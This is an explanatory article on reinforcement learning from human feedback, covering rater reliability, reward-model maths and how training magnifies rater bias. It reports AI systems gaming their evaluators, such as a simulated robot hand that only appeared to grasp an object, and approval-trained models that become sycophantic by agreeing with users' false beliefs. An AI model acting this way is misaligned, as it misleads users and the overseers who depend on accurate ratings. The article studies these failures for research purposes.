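# Human Judgement of Text Quality as a Training Signal for Language Models, and Its Limits

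## Background: training a model on what readers approve of

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its writing. People compare two or more responses to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the primary strategy for fine-tuning large language models before release, and listed GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it.

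The method rewards a reader's approval, which is a fair guide to quality for much of what people want from a language model. But readers also approve of answers that are false or that will harm them, and training then makes such answers more likely. Since the method's first experiments, researchers have studied how often this happens and what developers can do about it.

### Why text prediction is not enough

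A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the result a "document generator". It supplies a likely continuation of whatever text it is given, and the likely continuation of a request is not always a response to it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give examples from GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments, as if the request were one of a list of writing exercises. When they showed it some code and asked what a particular list was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. They chose these prompts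 to illustrate this problem, and GPT-3 did better with more careful prompting, so it already had at least some of the ability to follow instructions.

One remedy is to have people write good responses and train the model to imitate them. This helps a lot, and most developers still begin this way. But as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and the model also learns to reproduce the bad examples in the collection. Another remedy would be to define "good" in a formula and train the model to maximise it. Nobody has such a formula for a tactful letter. There was one for summaries, called ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, but it tracked people's opinions of summaries poorly.

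People can often recognise a good response without being able to write or define one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert says a core intuition for why the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an example in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip. Researchers spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backflips, and the robot learned a clumsy one. It learned a more elegant one from a person who watched pairs of short clips and chose the better attempt, about 900 times in under an hour.

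### The training loop

The process begins with prompts, some from users and some written by the developer's staff. The model writes two or more responses to each prompt. A rater, who may be a paid contractor or a user of the product, reads the responses and picks the best. These choices are called preference data. The developer uses them to train a reward model, which takes any prompt and response and returns a single number that is higher for responses raters would be more likely to choose.

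Developers use a reward model because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

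In Ouyang and colleagues' project, about 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts, four to nine responses at a time. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison. In the last stage, which used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, nobody read the responses that the policy was learning from.

### Correctness, approval and the learned reward

Suppose a parent asks whether honey would help a ten-month-old with a cough. One response, warm and well organised, explains that honey coats the throat and suggests half a teaspoon before bed. The other is a single flat sentence advising against honey before the first birthday because it can cause infant botulism. A rater with no medical training and only a few minutes may well prefer the first response, which would be reasonable advice for a three-year-old but is dangerous for this child.

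*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities involved in training a model on what readers approve of.

A response is correct if it is right by some standard that does not depend on the rater's impression. The honey answer is incorrect by this definition. In the experiments, a program counted as correct if it passed every test in its suite, which averaged 34 tests. An answer about a long passage counted as correct if it matched the verdict of several people who had read the passage without a time limit. Standards like these are usually too expensive to apply to every response in training.

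Approval is the judgement a rater actually gives, usually working alone and with limited time. Raters take shortcuts and miss subtle errors, so they can approve the wrong response.

The reward model learns to imitate raters' approval, so it picks up their weaknesses. It can also add its own errors, because it has to score responses unlike any the raters saw. If raters often prefer warm, orderly answers, the reward model will tend to reward warmth and order, even in answers to a question about drug doses that no rater read.

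Training uses only the learned reward, so it reinforces a response that scores well because it looks right as strongly as one that earns the same score by being right. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limit of the method, meaning that better execution can reduce the problem but not remove it while human approval remains the target.

Whether approval training makes a model more or less accurate depends on how closely raters' preferences follow the facts. If raters prefer true answers more often than not, a model trained for their approval will tend to become more truthful. Even a comparison between two wrong answers can be informative because, as Lambert notes, the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative.

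How closely readers' approval matches the goal depends heavily on the task. A joke succeeds if people laugh, and a poem can be judged by little except its readers' response, so for these approval is close to being the goal itself. Even then, the rater is seldom the person who asked for the text and has to guess what that person wanted. A diagnosis or a proof is right or wrong whoever reads it, so approval is only evidence that it is right, and weak evidence if the reader cannot check the reasoning. Judging is usually easier than writing, but not reliably for tasks like these, since many people who could not write a proof could not find the flaw in one either.

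Most requests fall somewhere in between. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. This suggests that approval was a sensible target for much of what those customers wanted, though a business letter or a product description can also contain false statements.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

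*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method, applying it to simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers had trained systems on human ratings before, but on much simpler problems. In the 2017 study, contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which was closer to the goal. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, which made the method affordable.

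The same project produced the first well-known case of raters approving of a result that the system had not achieved. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. Raters saw the scene from a single camera and could not judge depth. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Raters approved, and the reward model learned to predict their approval accurately. The researchers fixed the problem without changing the training algorithm, by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that raters could estimate depth.

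A second failure occurred in the game of Pong, in runs where a program supplied the verdicts from the game's true score, so human error could not have caused it. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the policy had moved on to kinds of play that the early comparisons did not cover. The learned reward can therefore be wrong even when the verdicts behind it are perfect. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally needs to continue throughout training.

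Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarising Reddit posts. In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those the posters had written. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate the human summaries. Part of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the summaries from a larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. Raters also scored accuracy separately, meaning whether the original post supported each statement, and the feedback-trained models did better on this too. These scores are still raters' opinions, but they deserve more weight than a general preference because the question was narrow and raters could check the source text.

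InstructGPT followed in 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 first on written demonstrations and then by RLHF. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. These preferences and the small amount of extra computation help explain why other developers adopted the method.

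The truthfulness results are more interesting than preference results like these, since it is not very surprising that training on approval produces approval. On tasks where the response should contain only information from a supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that tempt models into repeating common falsehoods. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on it about twice as often as GPT-3. However, the detailed results describe the improvement as "small but significant", and the smallest model did slightly worse than its GPT-3 counterpart.

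Ouyang and colleagues have real evidence that training built on approval can make a model more accurate. The evidence seems strongest where raters had the source in front of them and could catch inventions, as one would expect. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from RLHF itself, because the comparison is with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning and so includes the effect of the written demonstrations. The raters were also told to consider truthfulness, so the result might not carry over to raters who simply choose what they like.

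The finished models still gave some odd answers. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there were many theories and mentioned what "some experts believe". The researchers attributed this to a shortage of questions with false premises in the training data, rather than to the raters. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT did not say plainly, and listed factors that it said made prediction impossible. Here the researchers suspected the rating process, because the instructions had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had apparently learned to favour hedging in general.

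### Human verdicts in 2026

Approval is now one training signal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals that cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, as well as whether users like them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sorts current practice into human feedback, verifiable rewards (automatic checks, such as comparison with a known solution to a mathematics problem) and rubrics (written criteria that a language model applies to each response). This division largely follows the kinds of task described above. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes human preferences as the signal for subjective qualities and automatic checks as the signal for mathematics and code.

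Some developers have gone further and collect few or no new human judgements. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes dropping the conventional reward model. On tasks that are hard to check, the model under training grades responses itself, using rubrics and "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, keeps a stage called RLHF but takes all the scores from a ready-made reward model and collects no new human labels. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), language models are also making a growing share of the comparisons.

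People are still part of the process. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* finds that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, though it notes how little they disclose, and Lambert considers the balance of human and machine judgements behind the latest models unknown. Published recipes may therefore be a poor guide to what the largest companies do. OpenAI still employs people to rate ChatGPT conversations, according to a report by the news site 404 Media cited in Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026). Some raters are now expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters who place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. Such experts can reject well-written answers that are wrong, as a paediatrician would have done with the honey answer.

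## What a rater's verdict records

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the datasets that outsiders can analyse typically hold the prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the one the rater preferred. The label alone does not show who the rater was, what the developer had asked for or whether anyone checked any facts, and all of these affect how much a reader can infer from it about the response.

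### One judgement from start to finish

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. One of the fuller public accounts is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, which has released about 40,000 comparisons with its instructions to raters. Two contractors recruited and managed more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience in software engineering.

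A rater first decides whether to judge the task. The guidelines exclude several kinds of request, including those for medical, legal or financial advice. A rater who saw the question about honey and a baby's cough would have flagged it instead of judging it, so a reward model trained on this dataset learns little directly about such answers.

If the task is acceptable, the rater reads the conversation so far and two responses from different models. This text averages about 6,000 characters, or about a thousand words. The rater scores each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and writes 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness score. The rater then says which response is better and explains why in a sentence or two. Raters may use a search engine but not AI tools. The guidelines set no time limit and do not require a search, so raters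 can give the same label whether or not they checked details such as dates.

The instructions also define "better". Wang and colleagues told raters to go mainly by overall helpfulness and then by correctness, and within correctness to put following the user's instructions ahead of factual accuracy. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when criteria conflicted in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned from judgements made by a somewhat different standard from the one the researchers used to evaluate the result.

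Developers mostly ask raters to compare responses rather than score them separately, and the two methods can conflict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological experiments in which people chose one option but gave the rejected one a higher score. Interfaces also differ in whether they allow ties. NVIDIA's raters could choose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in either direction, or declare both responses invalid, but they could not declare a tie. The public comparison site Arena does allow ties. Lambert considers interface design more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes affect the verdicts.

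A comparison records only which response the rater preferred, and that response can still contain false statements. Wang and colleagues' guidelines include an example about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response says that Spain won on 13 July in Munich, and the other says that England won on 14 July in Berlin. In fact, Spain won on 14 July in Berlin. The guidelines tell raters to prefer the first response, although it contains two mistakes and the other only one, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner. This is sensible, but the label doesn't record that the date and city are wrong.

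Finally, the developer combines the verdicts on each comparison into one. Three to five people judged each of NVIDIA's comparisons. Wang and colleagues kept the three verdicts closest to one another and rounded their average, or discarded the comparison if even these three were far apart. Suppose that two raters call response B "better" (+2), one calls it "slightly better" (+1), one calls response A "better" (−2) and one calls A "much better" (−3). The three closest verdicts are +2, +2 and +1, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The dataset then records that B is better, although two of the five raters preferred A. Lambert notes that even when raters grade the strength of their preference, developers often train the reward model only on which response won, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

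### How often raters agree

Two raters choosing between two responses at random would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test for the job agreed on 77%. In Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit project, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time in the training data. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons first, agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that many of their disagreements came from oversights or different readings of the task, though people may also give way to a confident colleague.

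Some earlier results showed lower agreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports how often people made the same choice among four options, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their contractors only 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries.

Recent datasets mostly report agreement using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappa for the unfiltered individual verdicts behind two datasets, with 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA collection. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report 0.890, which they credit to strict recruitment and quality control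 as well as the removal of outlying verdicts. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, but keeping the three closest verdicts out of five will raise kappa whoever the raters are. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports similar filtering, with agreement on helpfulness scores starting low and reaching 0.706 after the developers removed unreliable raters and outlying scores. Kappa calculated after filtering measures agreement among the verdicts that were kept, so it is a poor guide to how often two raters would agree on a new pair of responses.

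Much of the disagreement seems to be legitimate. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the comparisons on which raters had split, and judged that over three quarters of the splits involved matters such as taste or an ambiguous request. Length was the most common cause in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In one example, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One wrote 356 words and the other 53, and raters differed over which answer they liked. Factual errors and other faults contributed to only 14% of the splits in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers' agreement on how to classify the splits was moderate (kappa just under 0.6).

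Raters also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where the same person had scored nearly the same material twice. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these pairs. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, the figure was 36%. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded request for much the same thing.

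When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers take this to mean that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency, but part of the difference could arise because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters were also using a long scale, often to judge contested values, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other, as in many ordinary comparisons.

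### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two raters each pick the better of two summaries 84% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²), about as often as Stiennon and colleagues' raters did. But two raters who each pick the better summary only 16% of the time would agree just as often, so the agreement rate doesn't show whether raters usually pick the better summary or the worse one.

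Few raters are that bad in general, but on a topic where a misconception is common, most of them can be wrong together. A majority vote helps only with unrelated mistakes. If three raters each err independently 30% of the time, the majority errs about 22% of the time. But if all three believe that honey is safe for babies, the majority is wrong whenever the question comes up. Discarding outliers can then make things worse by removing the correct verdict, such as that of the one paediatrician among five raters.

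Raters can also consistently judge a different quality from the one intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each may apply their own meaning reliably for months, and a test of each rater's consistency would not reveal the difference.

A developer who evaluates the finished model with the same raters will not discover any of this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls the practice "perilous", because a good result shows only that the model has fitted those raters' judgements, which may not capture what the researchers care about.

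### What raters miss

NVIDIA's raters wrote down their reasons, which are fairly reassuring. About half of the explanations in HelpSteer3-Preference contain words related to correctness, rising to 62% for science questions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes using a language model to sort the reasons in an earlier collection. About 90% mentioned helpfulness or similar qualities, about 6% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors such as agreement with the user. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance had worked, since earlier studies had found that style and agreement influence raters substantially. They may be right, but the raters knew which reasons they were supposed to have, and people do not always notice what has swayed them. A rater who cares about correctness can also overlook an error.

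Raters can overlook an error when they judge the text as a whole. Many summarisation benchmarks count a summary as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people instead accept a summary when most of it is right.

If each true sentence in a summary scores 1 and each false one scores 0, a summary with nine true sentences and one false one has an average score of 0.9. The strict rule uses the lowest score, which is 0, so the summary fails. A lenient rater who accepts any summary in which at least half the sentences are true will pass it. This rater gives the same label to a summary with one invented sentence as to a flawless one, so training a model on these labels does not favour the flawless one. The difference between the strict rule and the lenient rater matters more as texts get longer. If each sentence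 independently has a 5% chance of being false, about 40% of ten-sentence summaries fail the strict rule, while the lenient rater rejects almost none.

The four benchmarks in the study had one label per summary and none for single sentences, so Zhang, Feng and Zhou used five LLM judges (language models that grade text) to check whether the source supported each sentence. For each summary, they took the lowest and the average of each judge's sentence scores, and calculated which correlated better with the benchmark's label. They also collected the summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged a sentence, and checked a sample by hand.

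| Benchmark | Summaries | Sentences per summary | Judges whose average fitted the labels better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

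The weakness is that the scores come from language models. If a judge model wrongly flags one sentence in a good summary, the lowest score drops to 0 while the average barely changes. The average could therefore fit the raters' labels better just because the judge models make mistakes, even if every rater had applied the strict rule.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou anticipated this and calculated how many mistakes the judges could make before strict raters would look like averaging ones. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32% on AggreFact-Other, and the other two benchmarks had no limit. They then labelled 492 sentences themselves and found that the judges erred on between 10% and 29%, always below the relevant limit. But the samples were small, and on AggreFact-CNN the confidence intervals in the paper's detailed results extend past the limit for all five judges, although the main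 text describes them as below it. The calculation also assumes that judges err equally in both directions, but the judges were instructed to answer "not faithful" when in doubt.

Some of the labels have a further problem. Nobody rated the HaluEval summaries. HaluEval treated existing reference summaries as faithful and used ChatGPT to write false counterparts, so the largest of the four benchmarks provides no evidence about raters. In parts of the AggreFact collections, people marked individual errors and the benchmark then applied the strict rule to those marks. A mismatch there may mean that people overlooked an error, but not that they averaged. For two of the judges on AggreFact-Other, an implausibly lenient rule that accepts a summary if any sentence is true fitted the labels better than the average did.

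The correlations are therefore fairly weak evidence that raters average. The manual check is better evidence for the simpler claim that raters pass texts with false sentences in them. Excluding HaluEval, 37 of the 51 flagged sentences were unsupported. Some of these were trivial, such as a web page's invitation to click for more football news, but others were not, such as one summary's claim that Barcelona were six points clear, when the article had said that the manager was six games from winning the title.

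Zhang, Feng and Zhou also tested two collections of single sentences that people had labelled, splitting each sentence into about five claims. The average again fitted the human labels better, for all five judges on both collections. The judges unanimously flagged a claim in 14% of the sentences that people had accepted in one collection and 10% in the other. The researchers checked 20 of these cases and found a real error in 9. One sentence said that tax collection had risen by 40%, when the source said that it had reached 40%. Experts had labelled one of the two collections, so expertise does not prevent raters from missing such errors.

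*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to open questions, where raters have to find the evidence themselves, whereas raters of summaries have the source to hand. Three academics judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. The rounds covered recent events, everyday problems and questions with false premises. In the first two rounds they scored the answers from 1 to 5 on a range of criteria, and in the last they only reported errors.

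The evaluators tended to treat long answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant. They also confused the criteria, for instance by marking an answer down on correctness because it lacked depth. In one round the researchers asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Gemini correctly said so, but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported it. On another question about a train journey, one evaluator gave the answer the lowest score for relevance, another gave it a middling score and the third gave it the highest.

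The study is small, and all three evaluators belonged to the research team. It gives no ratio of errors caught to errors missed, and the evaluators' verdicts were checked against the judgement of two other team members. The chatbots date from the first half of 2025, so their mistakes may not be typical of later models. Still, the study shows that people with research training who know they are looking for errors can accept an answer because it looks thorough.

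### Experts, crowds and raters who use AI

Experts and crowd workers can differ a lot in their judgements. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares their ratings of how empathic a message is. Kappa between the two groups ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 across the qualities they judged, with a median of 0.33, and the crowd workers gave higher scores. Not all of this gap is error, because the experts were applying theories of empathy that the crowd workers had never studied, and an ordinary reader's opinion surely matters when the question is whether a message comforts people.

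Experts do not always agree with each other either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies on three qualities. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe, but only 0.40 for Endorse. When experts disagree this much, it is not obvious whose verdict a developer should train on.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) describes a study in which 468 crowd workers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while OpenAI's model o3 reached 0.58 with the workers' average. The model was therefore closer to typical opinion than most individual workers were, though this doesn't show that its assessments were right. When the researchers examined disagreements between the model and the workers, they usually sided with the model and suspected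 that the workers lacked knowledge or time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that crowd workers were also less reliable than other human coders at sorting texts into categories.

The benefit of expertise is harder to see in the published figures for ordinary preference data. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters with relevant degrees judged the science questions, but agreement between raters was about the same there (kappa of 0.894) as on general questions (0.896). Wang and colleagues had already removed the outliers from both sets, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the specialists caught more errors.

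Raters may now also ask a chatbot for the answer. Wang and colleagues mention that both contractors took measures to enforce NVIDIA's ban on AI tools, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports disabling copying and pasting for its crowd workers. These precautions do not show how common the practice is. A verdict copied from a chatbot enters the dataset as a human preference, and raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, including where it is wrong.

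## How verdicts become a reward, and how training magnifies their errors

Preference data is a list of pairs of responses, each with a winner, but reinforcement learning needs a score for any response the policy might write. Developers therefore fit scores to the verdicts, then fit a policy to the scores. Both calculations can be done by hand in a small case, which shows how a modest preference among raters can turn into something the model does almost every time.

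### Fitting scores to verdicts

The usual starting point is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response A a score, r(A), and assumes that a rater's choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, raters choose each half the time. A gap of 0.5 means that they choose the higher-scoring response 62% of the time, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these predictions, because they depend only on the gaps. A score therefore means little except in comparison with the scores of other responses to the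 same prompt.

A reward model is typically a language model altered to output a single number instead of the next word. Training adjusts it to reduce a penalty, called the loss, on each comparison in the preference data:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. When raters split, no pair of scores brings the average loss to zero, and the loss is lowest when the predicted split equals the actual one. If 62 raters in 100 prefer A to B, that happens when A scores log(62/38), or about 0.5 points, above B.

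That gap reflects how many raters chose A, not how strongly they felt or why. For a split of 62 to 38, the formula gives the same gap whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 62% of raters firmly want one kind of answer and 38% firmly want another. The second case is quite possible, given how much of the disagreement between raters comes from taste.

The formula also requires the gaps to add up. If A beats B by 73 to 27 and B beats C by the same margin, then A must beat C by 88 to 12. Raters' verdicts may not follow this pattern, in which case the reward model's scores fit them imperfectly.

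### Fitting a policy to scores

In the last stage of training, the developer looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible for each prompt:

(average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The prompt is x, a response is y, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y when given x. The starting model is π_base, which has usually already learned from written demonstrations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the policy's responses, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving, so a smaller β lets the policy move further with the same reward.

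This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The policy π* multiplies each response's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the response's score. Dividing by Z(x), the average weight under the starting model, makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other policy does better, because the quantity above equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second term lowers the total unless π equals π*.

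In an example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds, wrongly, that they think it can. Suppose that the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time and corrects them otherwise, and that raters shown one answer of each kind prefer the agreeing one 62% of the time. The reward gap is then about 0.5. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the ratio of agreeing to correcting answers by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7. The ratio rises from 30:70 to about 82:70, so the policy now agrees 54% of the time. The table extends the calculation to smaller values of β, and to raters who prefer the correcting answer by the same margin.

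| β | Relative weight of the answers raters prefer | Agreement if raters favour agreeing, 62–38 | Agreement if raters favour correcting, 62–38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.125 | 55 | 96% | 1% |

At β = 0.125, the policy agrees with the user 96% of the time, although 38% of raters would have preferred a correction. The policy matches the raters' 62–38 split only by coincidence, here at a β of about 0.37. A smaller β exaggerates the split, because the objective rewards the policy for giving the more popular answer as often as possible, not for matching the proportion of raters who prefer it.

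The last column shows why approval training can work so well with unreliable raters. A group that prefers the truth by only 62 to 38 can produce a policy that almost never repeats the error. But training magnifies the raters' preference in either direction, so if they slightly favour the truth on one topic and the error on another, the finished model can behave in opposite ways on the two.

### Which traits become more common

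Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g be 1 for a response that has some trait, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 for a response that lacks it. Let w be the response's weight, exp(r/β). The share of the trained policy's responses that have the trait is the starting model's average of g·w divided by its average of w. Subtracting the original share, which is the starting model's average of g, gives:

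change in share = Cov(g, w) / (average of w)

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's responses to the prompt. It is positive, and the trait becomes more common, exactly when exp(r/β) is higher on average for responses with the trait than for those without it.

This result applies to traits other than agreement, including ones the raters don't want or notice. If answers with numbered steps happen to be more accurate, and raters reward only accuracy, training will produce more numbered steps. The covariance depends on the starting model as well as the reward, so the same reward model can increase a trait in one policy and reduce it in another.

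If p is the share of responses that have the trait before training, the formula becomes:

change in share = p(1 − p) · (average weight with the trait − average weight without it) / (average of w)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so a model that is already sure of its answer barely shifts. This kind of training can only reweight responses that the starting model already gives, and a model that almost never endorses the muscle myth gives few endorsements to reweight. If the starting model agreed with the user 0.1% of the time instead of 30%, training at β = 0.25 would raise its rate of agreement to only 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues describe the effect as practically eliminated in such cases, but this holds only when optimisation is limited. At β = 0.125, the same model would agree 5% of the time, and further optimisation would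 raise that quickly.

Best-of-N selection, in which the developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, changes the model's behaviour in a similar way. A response wins if the other N − 1 all score lower. Let U be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than this one. The chance of winning against N − 1 others is then U^(N−1), and the result is:

change in share = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

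The weight is now a power of the response's rank, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. If every agreeing answer scored slightly above every correcting one, best-of-N would return a correction only when all N draws were corrections. Agreement would rise from 30% to 76% with four draws and 94% with eight. Real scores overlap, so agreement rises more slowly.

Shapira and colleagues also work out how biased the raters have to be. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can push the scores of the two groups apart. For each such pair, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the share preferring it to the share preferring the correction. If the average log-odds is positive and the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters accurately, agreeing answers get the higher average reward, and weak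 optimisation then makes agreement more common.

This condition differs from raters preferring agreement most of the time. Suppose raters prefer nine in ten agreeing answers to a correction 60% of the time, but reject the tenth, which is servile, 99% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of the pairs, but its average log-odds is slightly below zero because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Very weak optimisation would therefore make agreement a little rarer. At β = 1, however, training has almost eliminated the servile answers and moved probability to the other agreeing ones, so agreement rises from 30% to about 37%. As optimisation gets stronger, the result depends more on the highest-scoring responses of each kind than on the averages.

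### Testing the prediction

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added messages from a mistaken user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, as in the muscle example. In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt the researchers generated 128 responses, telling the model to support the user in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three openly available reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

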